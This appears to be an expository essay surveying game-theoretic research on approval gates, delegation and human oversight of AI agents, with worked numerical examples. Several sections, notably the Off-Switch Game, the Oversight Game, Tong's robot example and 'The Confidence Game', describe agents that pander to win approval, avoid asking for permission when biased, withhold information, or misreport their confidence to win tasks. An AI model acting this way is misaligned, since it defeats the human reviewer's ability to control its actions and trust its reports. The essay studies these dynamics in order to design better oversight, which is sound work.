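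*Decision processes, agency problems, and information* (Marino and Matsusaka, 2005) finds the same trade-off in how companies allocate capital. Delegating part of the decision leads to too many projects being approved, while letting the principal reject projects leads the agent to distort its information.

Deterrence in the running example depends on whether the reviewer can learn something from the size of a proposal. In the yes-or-no example, all proposals look alike to an uninformed principal, so none are deterred. Even a reviewer with a 50% catch rate deters no proposals in that example, because an agent whose proposal is refused is no worse off than if it had proposed nothing.

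A small penalty for being refused would change that. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 with each refusal. If it expects the reviewer to refuse half of its harmful proposals, it stops proposing projects worth less than −0.3, and the reviewer's gain rises from 0.015 to about 0.024. The weaker reviewer, who refuses 15% of harmful proposals, deters only the very worst projects, but this is enough to turn her loss of 0.0015 into a gain of about 0.0014. This works only if the agent bears the penalty. A human manager who has a project turned down may lose standing, but a language model that can try something else loses nothing unless its training has taught it to avoid refusals. Such training is risky because an agent can also avoid refusals by making harmful proposals look better.

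### Recommending what looks good

An agent often has several ways to do a job but proposes only one, so the principal must judge the proposal without knowing how good the alternatives were. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an agent that ranks the projects as the principal does. They disagree only about the fallback if no project is approved, which is worth something to the principal and nothing to the agent. For example, a department may want to hire somebody when the dean could spend the money elsewhere.

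The paper's numerical example could describe an agent that can speed up a program with either a rewrite, which is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, or a patch, which is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. Only the agent knows the actual values. If the user rejects its proposal, she spends the money on something else worth 5.2 to her.

If the agent always proposed the better option, it would propose the rewrite when the rewrite was worth 7 and the patch when the rewrite was worth 1. A proposed patch would be worth 5 on average. The user would approve every rewrite and refuse every patch, since 5 is less than 5.2. But an agent that expects this never proposes a patch. It proposes the rewrite even when the rewrite is worth 1, because it prefers a poor project to none.

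In the equilibrium that Che and colleagues describe, the user approves every rewrite and a quarter of the patches. When the rewrite is worth 1 and the patch 6, the agent proposes the patch, since a quarter of 6 is more than 1. When the rewrite is worth 1 and the patch 4, the agent is indifferent, since a quarter of 4 is 1. With a fallback of 5.2, it proposes the bad rewrite in a third of these cases. Proposed patches are then more likely to be worth 6, which raises their average value to 5.2. This equals the fallback, so the user is willing to approve some of them.

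Che and colleagues call this *pandering*. The agent leans towards whichever option is easier to get approved, even when both sides would be better off with the other. The favoured option can be the one with the worse reputation. Here it is the rewrite, although the patch is worth 5 on average and the rewrite only 4. Approval depends on how good an option looks once the agent has picked it over the other, and a rewrite that beats a patch must be excellent.

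The user's expected gain is 5.75. If she let the agent choose without review, she would always get the better project, and her gain would be 6. Delegation would remain the better choice until the fallback was worth 6. Under review, a better fallback can hurt her. As its value rises from 5 to 5.5, the agent has to pander more to make patches acceptable, and her gain falls from 6 to 5.5. Beyond 5.5, she rejects every proposal and takes the fallback.

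Che and colleagues extend the result to projects with a continuous range of values. If one project consistently looks better once the agent has recommended it, delegation is at least as good for the principal as advice whenever advice can influence her, and strictly better if there is any pandering. This is because a principal who approves only some of the patches must be indifferent between a proposed patch and the fallback. She would therefore do equally well by approving every proposal if the agent's proposals stayed the same. But the proposals would improve, because an agent that is sure of approval has no reason to pander.

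She can do better if she can commit to a rule. In the example, she could promise to approve all rewrites and a quarter of the patches, as before. The agent would then be willing to propose the better option every time, and with a fallback of 5.2 she would gain about 6.08. (The paper gives 6.6 for this rule, which is correct only when the fallback is itself worth 6.6.) She needs the promise because proposed patches are now worth only 5 on average, less than the fallback, so she would prefer to refuse them all. When project values are continuous, the best rule approves the less convincing project more often than she would without a commitment, but not always, and some pandering remains. Che and colleagues point out that she can get this result by appointing a reviewer who cares about the fallback more than the agent does but less than she does. In a company, this might be a team leader who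 feels some of the cost of a project but doesn't pay for it.

The principal also benefits from knowing that the agent had a choice. If only the rewrite or only the patch were available, she would refuse it, because each is worth less than 5.2 on average. When both are available, knowing that the agent chose one over the other makes the chosen option worth approving at least some of the time. The agent therefore never gains by hiding an option if it can prove the option exists. An approval screen that lists the alternatives the agent rejected helps both the user and the agent, even if the user can't evaluate those alternatives herself.

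However, pandering gets worse when the principal learns only how the projects compare with each other, and not how either compares with the fallback. This information makes one recommendation more convincing than the other without helping her decide whether to approve anything. She would be better off without it unless she could commit to ignoring it.

The case for delegation here assumes that the principal and the agent agree about the projects themselves. Che and colleagues note that full delegation becomes less attractive when the agent also favours some projects for its own reasons, as a seller does when one product has a higher margin.

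### An agent with a favourite

Chiba and Leong (2023), in *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games*, combine pandering with a bias toward one of the projects and find that the two can offset each other. In one example, a city asks an outside adviser whether to build a bridge or a pool, though it can also build nothing. The adviser's reputation grows if the chosen project succeeds, but the city bears the whole cost.

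In their model, only one of the two projects would succeed, and each is equally likely to be that project. The agent has evidence about which one would succeed, and makes its recommendation before anyone knows the cost. Suppose the evidence is right three times out of four, and a successful bridge is worth 1 to the principal and a successful pool 0.5. If she trusts the agent, she approves a recommended bridge whenever it costs less than 0.75 and a recommended pool whenever it costs less than 0.375. With costs spread evenly over a wide range, she approves recommended bridges twice as often as recommended pools.

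Consider an agent with no bias, which also values a successful bridge at 1 and a successful pool at 0.5. Its evidence points to the pool. An honest recommendation has a 75% chance of being right, but a successful pool is worth half as much as a successful bridge and the pool is approved half as often. If recommending a bridge that is certain to succeed is worth 1 to the agent, recommending the pool is worth 0.19. Recommending the bridge is worth 0.25, although the bridge will probably fail. The agent therefore panders, and in equilibrium it reports evidence for the pool only 40% of the time.

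If the agent instead values a successful pool at 1, twice as much as the principal does, an honest recommendation is worth 0.38 to it and it tells the truth. Its preference for pools cancels its incentive to recommend whatever is easier to get approved. The table shows the principal's expected gain as a share of what she would get from an agent that always reported its evidence truthfully. It uses the kinds of equilibrium that Chiba and Leong consider.

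| Agent's value for a successful pool | Approval gate | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (no bias) | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 77% | 71% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% |

The principal's gain rises with the bias and then falls, and a larger bias doesn't consistently favour either the gate or advice. At a value of 7, the agent sometimes recommends the pool when its evidence favours the bridge. A principal who took this as advice would build the bridge anyway, so the recommendation would have no effect. At a gate she can't switch projects, and she still learns something from the recommendation. At a value of 10, the agent recommends the pool whatever its evidence. Under advice she can ignore it and build the bridge if the cost is low enough, but at a gate she can only choose between the pool and nothing.

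Full delegation is the worst of the three arrangements in this example, because an agent that pays none of the cost builds something however expensive it is. Che and colleagues could recommend delegation because they considered fallbacks modest enough for the agent's recommendation to be worth following. Before delegating a choice among projects, a user should therefore first ask whether the agent takes their cost into account. If it doesn't, she should keep the power to refuse and, if the agent has a strong favourite, also the power to pick a different project.

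## Allowing for the effort of reviewer and agent

A principal gains little from the power to refuse a project, or to pick a different one, if she doesn't know what the projects would do. Apart from a single term for the effort of review, the calculations so far have left out the work of finding this out. Somebody has to read the code, run the tests or find out who still uses a branch, and how much of this work each side does depends partly on who will decide.

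*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority can always overrule her agent. But if she hasn't looked into a proposal and expects it to be better than nothing, she does best to approve it, which gives the agent real authority. One of the paper's examples is an external examiner who gets involved only when the thesis arrives and by then usually has to accept it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that support managers' decisions. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if a manager still signs off.

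### Why closer review can weaken the agent's effort

In Aghion and Tirole's model, several projects look alike until somebody investigates them, and some are so bad that nobody would pick one without investigating. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability e, which also measures the agent's effort. Each has a favourite project. If a program is slow, for example, the user might prefer the fix that is easiest to maintain, while the agent prefers the one that runs fastest.

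Under review, a principal who has learned the values picks her own favourite. If only the agent has learned them, it proposes its favourite and she approves. If neither has, nothing happens. The agent's work therefore makes a difference only when she has learned nothing, which has probability 1 − E. Suppose that effort costs the agent ce²/2 and that its favourite project is worth b to it. A little more effort then costs ce and brings (1 − E)b, so the agent chooses

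effort under review = (1 − E) × b/c

Under delegation, an agent that has learned the values always gets its favourite. One that hasn't can still follow the principal's suggestion, which gives it a share β of its full benefit. Work now pays even when she is well informed, and the agent chooses

effort under delegation = (1 − βE) × b/c

For example, suppose the principal learns the values half the time, b/c is 0.8, and her favourite project gives the agent half of its full benefit. The agent's effort is then 0.4 under review and 0.6 under delegation. If her favourite is worth 1 to her and the agent's favourite is worth α, her expected gain is E + (1 − E)eα under review and eα + (1 − e)E under delegation.

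| Worth of the agent's favourite to the principal (α) | Gain under review | Gain under delegation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Delegation is better than approval when α exceeds 0.75. The example holds the reviewer's own knowledge fixed, but in the full model she also investigates less after delegating.

Who holds the authority matters only when both sides have learned the values, because if only one has, that side decides. With α = 0.8, giving up control lowers the principal's expected payoff by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. The agent's extra effort of 0.2 raises it by 0.06, since each additional success by the agent gives her 0.8 instead of the 0.5 she could expect from her own search. With α = 0.6, the loss is 0.08 and the gain only 0.02. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect principals to keep decisions about activities they already know well, where the agent's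 initiative adds little.

Reviewing only occasionally can leave the principal worse off than not reviewing at all. With α = 0.8, a principal who keeps formal authority but never investigates gains 0.64, because the agent's effort rises to 0.8. If she learns the values a fifth of the time, its effort drops to 0.64 and her gain to 0.61. She has to learn them about 44% of the time before reviewing makes her better off, even if we ignore her own effort. She might like to promise to investigate less often, but she gains by knowing more whatever effort the agent makes, so the agent has little reason to believe her.

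The principal can get around this by letting the agent start without approval and making the work hard to stop. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. If stopping is worthwhile only for the most important fifth of tasks, and the agent can't tell in advance which those are, its effort in the example is 0.56, close to the 0.6 under full delegation.

Aghion and Tirole's argument that closer checking discourages an agent's effort applies to the search for good options. Where both sides know in advance which action is wrong, as with embezzlement, they note that closer checking makes the agent behave better. A user who wants to stop an AI agent from copying credentials should therefore not check less for fear of discouraging it. Her checks are more likely to discourage useful work when she has asked the agent to find the best design.

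The loss of control also depends on what the two sides disagree about. In the model in *Credibility, efficiency and the structure of authority* (Hidir and Migrow, 2021), the principal and the agent agree once they know the facts and differ only over what to do without them. A principal who is good at finding facts can delegate without loss, because an agent that has learned nothing follows her advice. If the agent is the better investigator, the principal should generally keep the decision and follow the agent's recommendation when she has learned nothing herself. The second case, which resembles a slow human reviewer with a fast AI agent, favours an approval step.

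### When the reviewer stops looking

The reviewer's effort also responds to the agent's effort. Knowing the values is worth 1 to her, and approving whatever the agent proposes is worth αe, so the benefit of investigating is 1 − αe. This benefit falls from 0.76 when α = 0.6 and e = 0.4 to 0.19 when both are 0.9. Some of the reflexive approval that Anthropic suspects among Claude Code users may therefore be a reasonable response to an agent that is usually right.

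In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans study a principal who can give a decision to a person or an AI. If she needs the person to keep learning about the choices, she is more likely to give that person the authority. In that case she also invests less in the AI's reliability and may adopt a biased AI, even though an unbiased one could make choices closer to what she wants.

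When a reviewer is overloaded, real authority shifts to the agents even if the rules stay the same. Suppose the reviewer in the example takes on a second agent and splits her attention, so that she learns the values a quarter of the time for each. Each agent's effort rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the share of tasks on which the agent effectively decides rises from 20% to 45%. With α = 0.6, her gain per agent falls from 0.62 to 0.52, but her total gain from the two agents is 1.04.

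Aghion and Tirole find that the best number of subordinates always leaves the superior overloaded, in the sense that the last one wouldn't be worth having if the others' behaviour stayed the same. Overload makes her promise not to interfere believable. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls the number of AI agents that one expert can reliably oversee a crucial question, to be answered in terms of fatigue and error rates. Aghion and Tirole's reason for exceeding the number a reviewer can comfortably manage applies only if the agents work harder when she checks them less.

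Urgency has a similar effect, because delay uses up part of the project's value. The shorter a project's useful life, the sooner the principal stops investigating and approves. An agent whose project doesn't suit the principal might therefore want to hold its proposal back until little time remains, though Aghion and Tirole point out that a late proposal could make her suspicious.

An agent may also have a reason to make its proposals hard to check. If the principal learns the values, she chooses her favourite, and the agent gets a share β of its full benefit. If she doesn't, the agent gets its full benefit with probability e. In the example, β is 0.5 and e is 0.4 under review, so the agent is willing to help her investigate. If β were below 0.4, it would withhold helpful information. Under delegation it would always share such information, since she could no longer use it to overrule the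 agent.

These results assume that approving a proposal unread does no harm. When some proposals would do damage, a principal who hasn't investigated can still use her formal authority by refusing approval until the agent supplies evidence that its proposal isn't one of them. She needs evidence she can verify with little effort, such as a list of the files a command would delete, because an unsupported assurance would be only advice.

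### Authority and effort in the laboratory

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned the model into a card game and ran it with 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich. In the main version, a principal played with a new, randomly chosen agent in each of ten rounds. They saw 36 cards, one of which lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Among the rest, one card was the principal's favourite and another was the agent's, each worth 40 points to the player who favoured it, and the other 33 paid nothing. The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose a card or give that right to the agent. Each player then bought a chance of seeing all the cards, at a cost that rose with the square of the chance, up to 25 points for certainty.

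Participants used authority much as the theory predicts, but principals kept control far too often. Principals who had kept control and seen the cards always took their own favourite, while those who hadn't seen them followed the agent's recommendation 94% of the time.

| Agent's favourite pays the principal | Principal's favourite pays the agent | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Principal's earnings, control kept | Principal's earnings, delegated |
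| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 14% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 36% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 43% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

The earnings alone don't prove that principals who kept control should have delegated, because principals chose for themselves whether to delegate. Fehr and colleagues therefore also asked principals how much effort they expected from the agent. Given those expectations, delegating would have earned them more in 68% of the cases where they kept control in the third version, and in 92% in the fourth. Practice helped only partly, as principals in a 50-round version with a stronger reason to delegate did so 57% of the time in the last 25 rounds.

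A dislike of being overruled seems to explain much of this. Other things equal, a principal who had delegated, seen the cards and watched the agent choose differently was about 37 percentage points less likely to delegate in the next round. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people want to avoid regretting their decision to delegate. Someone who insists on approving an AI agent's every step may likewise be giving up some of the benefit of delegating in order to feel in control.

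Players in control also investigated more than the theory predicts, and subordinates less, in one version by roughly ten percentage points each. Depending on the version, 30% to 50% of subordinates made no effort, although a little effort cost almost nothing. Review may therefore discourage human agents more than the theory predicts. The diligence of the players in control is a weaker guide to how carefully people will review AI agents' proposals, because the players made one decision at a time and had their own money at stake.

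*Perceived Legitimacy and Motivation Effects of Authority* (Herz and Zihlmann, 2024) used the same game to separate motivation from pay. The experimenters cut what the agent received from the principal's favourite project. When the principal keeps control, this cut doesn't change the agent's financial reason to investigate, because the agent's work matters only when the principal has learned nothing and approves the agent's favourite. Agents still put in about 7% less effort, and the drop was larger among those who came to see the principal's control as less legitimate. The equations leave out this reaction, and how students behaved is weak evidence of whether a language model would react the same way.

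### How not checking becomes a habit

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal knows the limits of her own information. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) instead models users who have to learn from experience how far to trust an AI system. They can choose among five strategies: reconstructing every argument themselves, working jointly with the system, auditing its output before use, checking only when the stakes are high, and accepting output by default. After each use, a user may change strategy depending on how competent the system seems, which errors she has noticed, and how much work checking takes.

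Users who don't check notice few errors, so the second signal gives them little reason to start. Hila expects people who care most about the quantity of output to begin with high trust, take fluent answers as a sign of quality and settle into accepting them. Users who begin by distrusting the system may instead settle into selective checking, because they catch enough errors to see that checking is useful.

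Competition can spread the habit of skipping checks. Hila describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each person does better by not checking, whatever others do, but everyone would be better off if all checked. Users who check fall behind and stop checking. In Hila's equation, a user's payoff from relying on AI is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus a gain from working the way others do. Suppose that effort is 1 and that, as everyone adopts the habit, quality falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while the gain from conformity rises from 0 to 0.4. Each user's payoff then rises from 0.9 to 1.0, even though quality has fallen by a third.

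Hila assumes these relationships and does not estimate them from data, so a company can't use the model to determine whether its reviewers are already locked in. The model does suggest that asking reviewers to be more careful won't be enough where careful work puts them at a disadvantage. Audits and penalties can change those payoffs, and an audit also reveals errors that users would never have noticed.

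### Whether an AI agent's effort responds

The theory's account of the reviewer still applies when the agent is an AI, because she is still a person with limited time. Its account of the agent applies only if the AI searches less thoroughly when it expects her to overrule it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the terms "principal" and "agent" transfer cleanly to AI but the assumption that the agent pursues its own interests does not, and replaces that assumption with misalignment and behavioural drift. An agent can have a bias of this kind without being averse to effort. Aghion and Tirole's other reason for delegating, that people will work for less if they control what matters to them, has no obvious counterpart for software that doesn't choose its job.

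Some evidence suggests that language models respond to incentives in games. According to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), Kirshner and colleagues (2025) had models play principals who chose contracts and agents who chose costly effort. The models preferred enforceable incentives to relying on trust, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to the predicted equilibrium. But choosing effort in such a game is quite different from searching a real repository less carefully because a reviewer is likely to pick something else.

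*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies an agent that chooses both a language model and an effort level, such as the number of tokens the model may use. The agent could be a company that sells AI services and pays for the computing. In simulations calibrated on two sets of test questions, both sides used algorithms that learn by trial which choices give the highest payoff. They ended up close to the predicted equilibrium, so software can learn to adjust effort to rewards when those rewards drive its learning. Neither experiment varies who has the final say, so neither shows that a language model works harder when nobody can overrule it.

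Until someone shows this, a user who sets the agent's effort herself has no reason to delegate in order to motivate it. If effort is 0.6 under both arrangements and α is 0.8, she gains 0.74 under review and 0.68 under delegation. Saving her own time is still a reason to stop reviewing. Learning the values half the time adds 0.26 to what she would get by approving everything unread, but only about 0.05 if the agent's effort and α are both 0.95. Dessein's case for delegation is also unaffected, because it depends on how an agent uses facts it already has.

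## Letting the agent decide when to ask for approval

A reviewer with limited time would like to read only the proposals that need her attention. The agent is often best placed to identify them, so a designer can let it act alone and ask for approval when it sees a reason to. With the gates described so far, the reviewer had to approve every proposal. When the agent decides what to submit, she can't refuse the actions it takes without asking.

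### What an agent gains by asking

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a robot would leave a decision to a human who can switch it off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

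Suppose an action is worth +1 to both the robot and the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, while switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts without waiting, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it waits, a human who knows what she wants permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6. As long as the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, it does best to wait for a human who always decides correctly.

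Human mistakes reduce this advantage. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e, or 0.6 − e. At e = 0.4 this equals the 0.2 that the robot gets by acting, so the robot should ask only if she is wrong less than 40% of the time.

The surer an agent is of its action, the more reliable the human must be for asking to help. If the action is good with probability p, where p is at least a half, asking helps only if the human's error rate e is below 1 − p. An agent that is 95% sure gains nothing by asking someone who is wrong 10% of the time. This rule applies the earlier formula for the gain per proposal to a single action, using the agent's own estimate of the danger instead of an average.

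The table shows why a designer might let the agent choose when to ask for approval. Half of the agent's actions are routine, with a 98% chance of being good, and half are doubtful, with a 60% chance. The human is wrong 10% of the time.

| Rule | Value of a routine action | Value of a doubtful action | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent never asks | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| The agent always asks | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
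| The agent asks only about doubtful actions | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The selective rule gives the best result and takes half as much of the human's time as asking about everything. But it relies on the agent to recognise which of its actions are doubtful. If the agent wrongly believes its doubtful actions are 95% likely to be good, it never asks, and the average falls to 0.58. In that case, the human would do better to require approval for every proposal.

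An earlier version of the paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), argues for designing agents that are uncertain about their objectives, because this uncertainty gives them a reason to defer. The original analysis assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution and that the human errs more often when her two options are close in value. Reviewers who tire or approve by reflex don't follow that pattern of error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and proves that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

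All of this requires the agent to share the human's goal. Suppose instead that it values every action 0.4 more than she does, so a good action is worth 1.4 to it and a bad one −0.6. It still gains by asking a human who never makes mistakes, because it also wants her to stop the bad actions. But it doesn't ask if she is wrong more than 22% of the time. When her error rate is between 22% and 40%, the agent doesn't ask even though she would benefit from being asked.

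An agent with a bias above 1 values even actions that are bad for the human, so it never asks for approval. The same is true of any agent that wants to act regardless of how the action affects the human. Making such an agent less certain of the human's wishes won't lead it to ask, because its goal doesn't depend on them.

### When each side knows something different

In the Off-Switch Game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side see only part of the situation. They kept the shared goal, the rational human and the assumption that asking does not reduce the payoff. They note that Freedman and Gleave (2022) had shown this last assumption to be necessary for the original result. In the first example above, if asking reduced the payoff by 0.5, the value of asking would fall to 0.1, and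 the robot would do better to act.

In one example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the code for the job suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and this table shows what running it is worth.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
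| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and accepts on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. Their expected payoff is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This helps because the user would give the wrong answer about legacy code on both versions, refusing it on 1.0, where it works, and accepting it on 2.0, where it fails.

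She would do better still if the agent's request included the type of code. She could then run the code only where it works, for an expected payoff of 2, and the agent could ask every time at no loss. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, there is an optimal arrangement in which the agent always asks if it can pass on everything it has observed, and one in which it never needs to ask if the human can pass on everything she has observed. A designer who wants an agent to keep asking should therefore first give it a good way to report what it has found.

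Smaller improvements in what the human knows can make the agent ask for approval less often. In a second version of the example, the operating system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code may be of type A or type B, all equally likely.

| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. The code loses 0.75 on average across those two versions, so she refuses on both and accepts on version 2.0. The agent then does best by asking about both types of code, and the expected payoff is 1.

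If she can see the full version number, she still refuses on version 1.0 but now accepts on 1.1, where the code gains 0.5 on average. Those choices are right for type B code but wrong for type A, which works on 1.0 and does damage on 1.1. The agent therefore runs type A code without asking and consults her only about type B. It consults her half as often as before, even though she knows more, and the expected payoff rises to 1.33.

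Garber and colleagues show that giving the agent less information or a larger vocabulary of messages can also make it ask for approval less often. In one of their constructions, adding a single message turns an agent that always asks into one that almost never does.

The number of requests is thus a poor measure of how much control the human has. An agent may act alone either because it shares her goal and her answer would make things worse, or because it is biased and her answer would interfere with its own goal.

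### When autonomy can't hurt the human

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) looked for conditions under which a human needn't worry about an agent that prefers to act alone. In their model, a fixed pretrained system proposes an action at each step of a task. The agent chooses whether to act on the proposal or ask the human, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. If the agent asks and the human oversees, she may replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the action goes ahead. Overman and Bayati didn't let the human override an agent that doesn't ask, because they wanted to isolate what would make an agent defer voluntarily.

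Their Theorem 1 concerns an agent that switches from asking to acting at one point in the task. If the switch doesn't make the agent worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either. The theorem needs two conditions:

- The interaction must be a *potential game*. This means that a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes its behaviour.
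- Apart from its effect on the potential, being asked must not benefit the human. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption.

In the proof, the agent's gain from switching equals the rise in the potential. The human's payoff changes by the same amount plus a remainder, which cannot be negative under the ask-burden assumption. She therefore gains at least as much as the agent.

The potential condition excludes most of the conflicts that a reviewer would worry about. Suppose a single action would lower the human's payoff by 0.2 and raise the agent's by 0.2, and payoffs depend only on whether it goes ahead. The action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the human oversees. If the agent asks, the human gains 0.2 by overseeing, so the potential must be 0.2 higher when the action is stopped than when it goes ahead. But if the human oversees, the agent loses 0.2 by asking, so the potential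 must also be 0.2 lower, which is impossible. In a one-step game like this, a potential exists only if stopping the action changes both sides' payoffs by the same amount, so the agent can't have any bias.

Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as design specifications. The simplest way to meet them is to train both players on the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. The guarantee then follows directly, because the agent and the human have identical payoffs. They also describe a design based on strict shutdown that satisfies both conditions without identical rewards.

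The guarantee weakens if the rewards differ slightly. Suppose each side's reward departs from a shared one by at most κ at every step, and each step counts γ times as much as the step before. A switch that benefits the agent can then lower the human's total discounted reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 40, while reaching the goal in the paper's grid test gives a reward of only 10. The limit is a worst case, but it does not rule out serious harm from a small difference in rewards in a long task.

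In the grid test, an agent learned an efficient route, and the experimenters then placed lava across it in three places. Entering lava reduced the reward by 50, while asking and overseeing each reduced it by 0.1. The simulated human had no information about the route and, when overseeing, replaced the proposed step with a random safe one. The agent and the simulated human learned separately from the shared reward. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, while the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%.

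A second test used 144 tasks in which a user's instructions to a tool-using assistant leave out an important detail, such as how much to buy in a first trade on an exchange. One language model played the agent and another played the human, each with about 30 billion parameters. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the model playing the human oversaw at similar rates. Two learners can therefore coordinate well if they share a reward that already penalises the risky steps. The tests don't show how a real person would respond, or whether an agent with a different objective would ask.

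### A warning that the reviewer ignores

An agent may not ask for approval of an action it knows is dangerous, even when it shares the human's goal. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) uses the same choices as the Oversight Game but gives each side private information. The human knows how much she values each outcome, and the agent knows how good its proposal is.

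In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a top shelf with a fast, long-reaching grasp. Its sensors can detect a broken shelf bracket that the operator can't see from the floor. If the rack is sound, the grasp is worth 430 to her. If the bracket is broken, the stack will probably topple, and the grasp is worth −840. She puts the probability of a broken bracket at 0.30, so she expects the grasp to be worth

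0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49

Suppose the robot finds that the bracket is broken. Asking for approval lowers their shared payoff by 100, because it interrupts the work. If the operator doesn't treat a request as evidence of danger, she still expects a payoff of +49 from the grasp and approves it. The robot foresees that asking would only add to the loss, so it proceeds without asking, even though it knows the grasp is harmful. Both want the same outcome, but neither could improve the result by changing only their own behavior.

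They can avoid the accident if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer from a request that the bracket is broken, and she stops the robot, so they lose 100 instead of 840. One doubt remains, because the robot doesn't know whether this operator is harmed by the hazard. Some operators might value the grasp even with a broken bracket. Let t be the probability that she is one of those it would harm, which is 0.5 in the example. The expected gain from the shared understanding, before anyone has checked the bracket, is

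0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

This figure averages over both types of operator, but the +49 is the expected payoff for only the type that the hazard harms. Her gain is 0.30 × (840 − 100) = 222, which raises her expected payoff from 49 to 271.

Under this understanding, asking is worthwhile whenever t is above 100/840, or about 0.12. The probability of a hazard doesn't matter, because the robot asks only when there is one. Without the understanding, the operator is willing to oversee only if she thinks the probability of a hazard is above 430/1270, or about 0.34.

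As a result, a safer robot can leave her worse off. If the probability of a hazard is 0.35, she is suspicious enough to stop the robot when it asks. The robot therefore asks about every broken bracket, and her expected payoff is 0.65 × 430 − 0.35 × 100, or about 245. If maintenance lowers the probability to 0.30, she begins to trust the robot, it no longer asks, and her expected payoff drops to 49.

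Making the robot ask before every grasp wouldn't help either. She would learn nothing from its requests, so she would approve them all, and the asking itself would turn her expected gain of 49 into a loss of 51. In this example, letting the robot decide when to ask can be better than requiring approval every time, but only if it asks sparingly and she knows that it does.

Reviewers may well overlook what a request implies. Garber and colleagues also study a human who decides as if the agent's choice to ask carried no information. They cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps ahead about the other player. They show that giving more information to a human who reasons this way can even lower the payoff, which can't happen with a fully rational one. A designer can reduce the problem by having the agent give its reason in each request. The operator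 doesn't have to work out why the robot asked if her screen shows that it has found a broken bracket.

If the same hazard persists over many rounds, the operator can also learn about it from experience. In Tong's example, nine out of ten grasps from a broken rack end in a toppled stack or a dropped item, and neither ever happens with a sound rack. She has to have an accident to learn this way that the rack is broken, though one is usually enough.

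The robot can instead ask even though she will ignore the first request. It loses 100 in that round, but from the next round on she knows about the hazard and can stop the robot. Tong shows that asking is better than always acting in silence if t is above 0.12 divided by the weight the two sides give to the next round. With a weight of 0.9, the threshold is about 0.13. It is not yet known whether asking is also better than letting her learn from an accident. Tong says the same analysis applies to a coding agent that knows its change will expose a hidden bug and reports to a chief executive who can't read the code.

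### Claiming confidence to win the task

The operator can believe Tong's robot because it has no reason to misrepresent a hazard, but an agent that gains by acting does. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines an agent that earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task.

In the experiments, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.5 or pay the agent 0.1 to attempt it, so she is better off delegating only if the agent's chance of success is above 0.6. The agent knows this chance, which is 0.85 for an easy task and 0.15 for a hard one. It reports one of the two numbers, and she decides whether to delegate. When the agent honestly reports 0.15, it is in effect asking her to take over.

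Some agents always report the truth, while strategic ones try to maximise their fees. The user doesn't know which kind she has, or how often the agent finds its tasks easy. If she doesn't delegate, she never learns whether the agent would have succeeded. The game lasts two rounds, so a strategic agent must weigh its first-round fee against its reputation in the second round.

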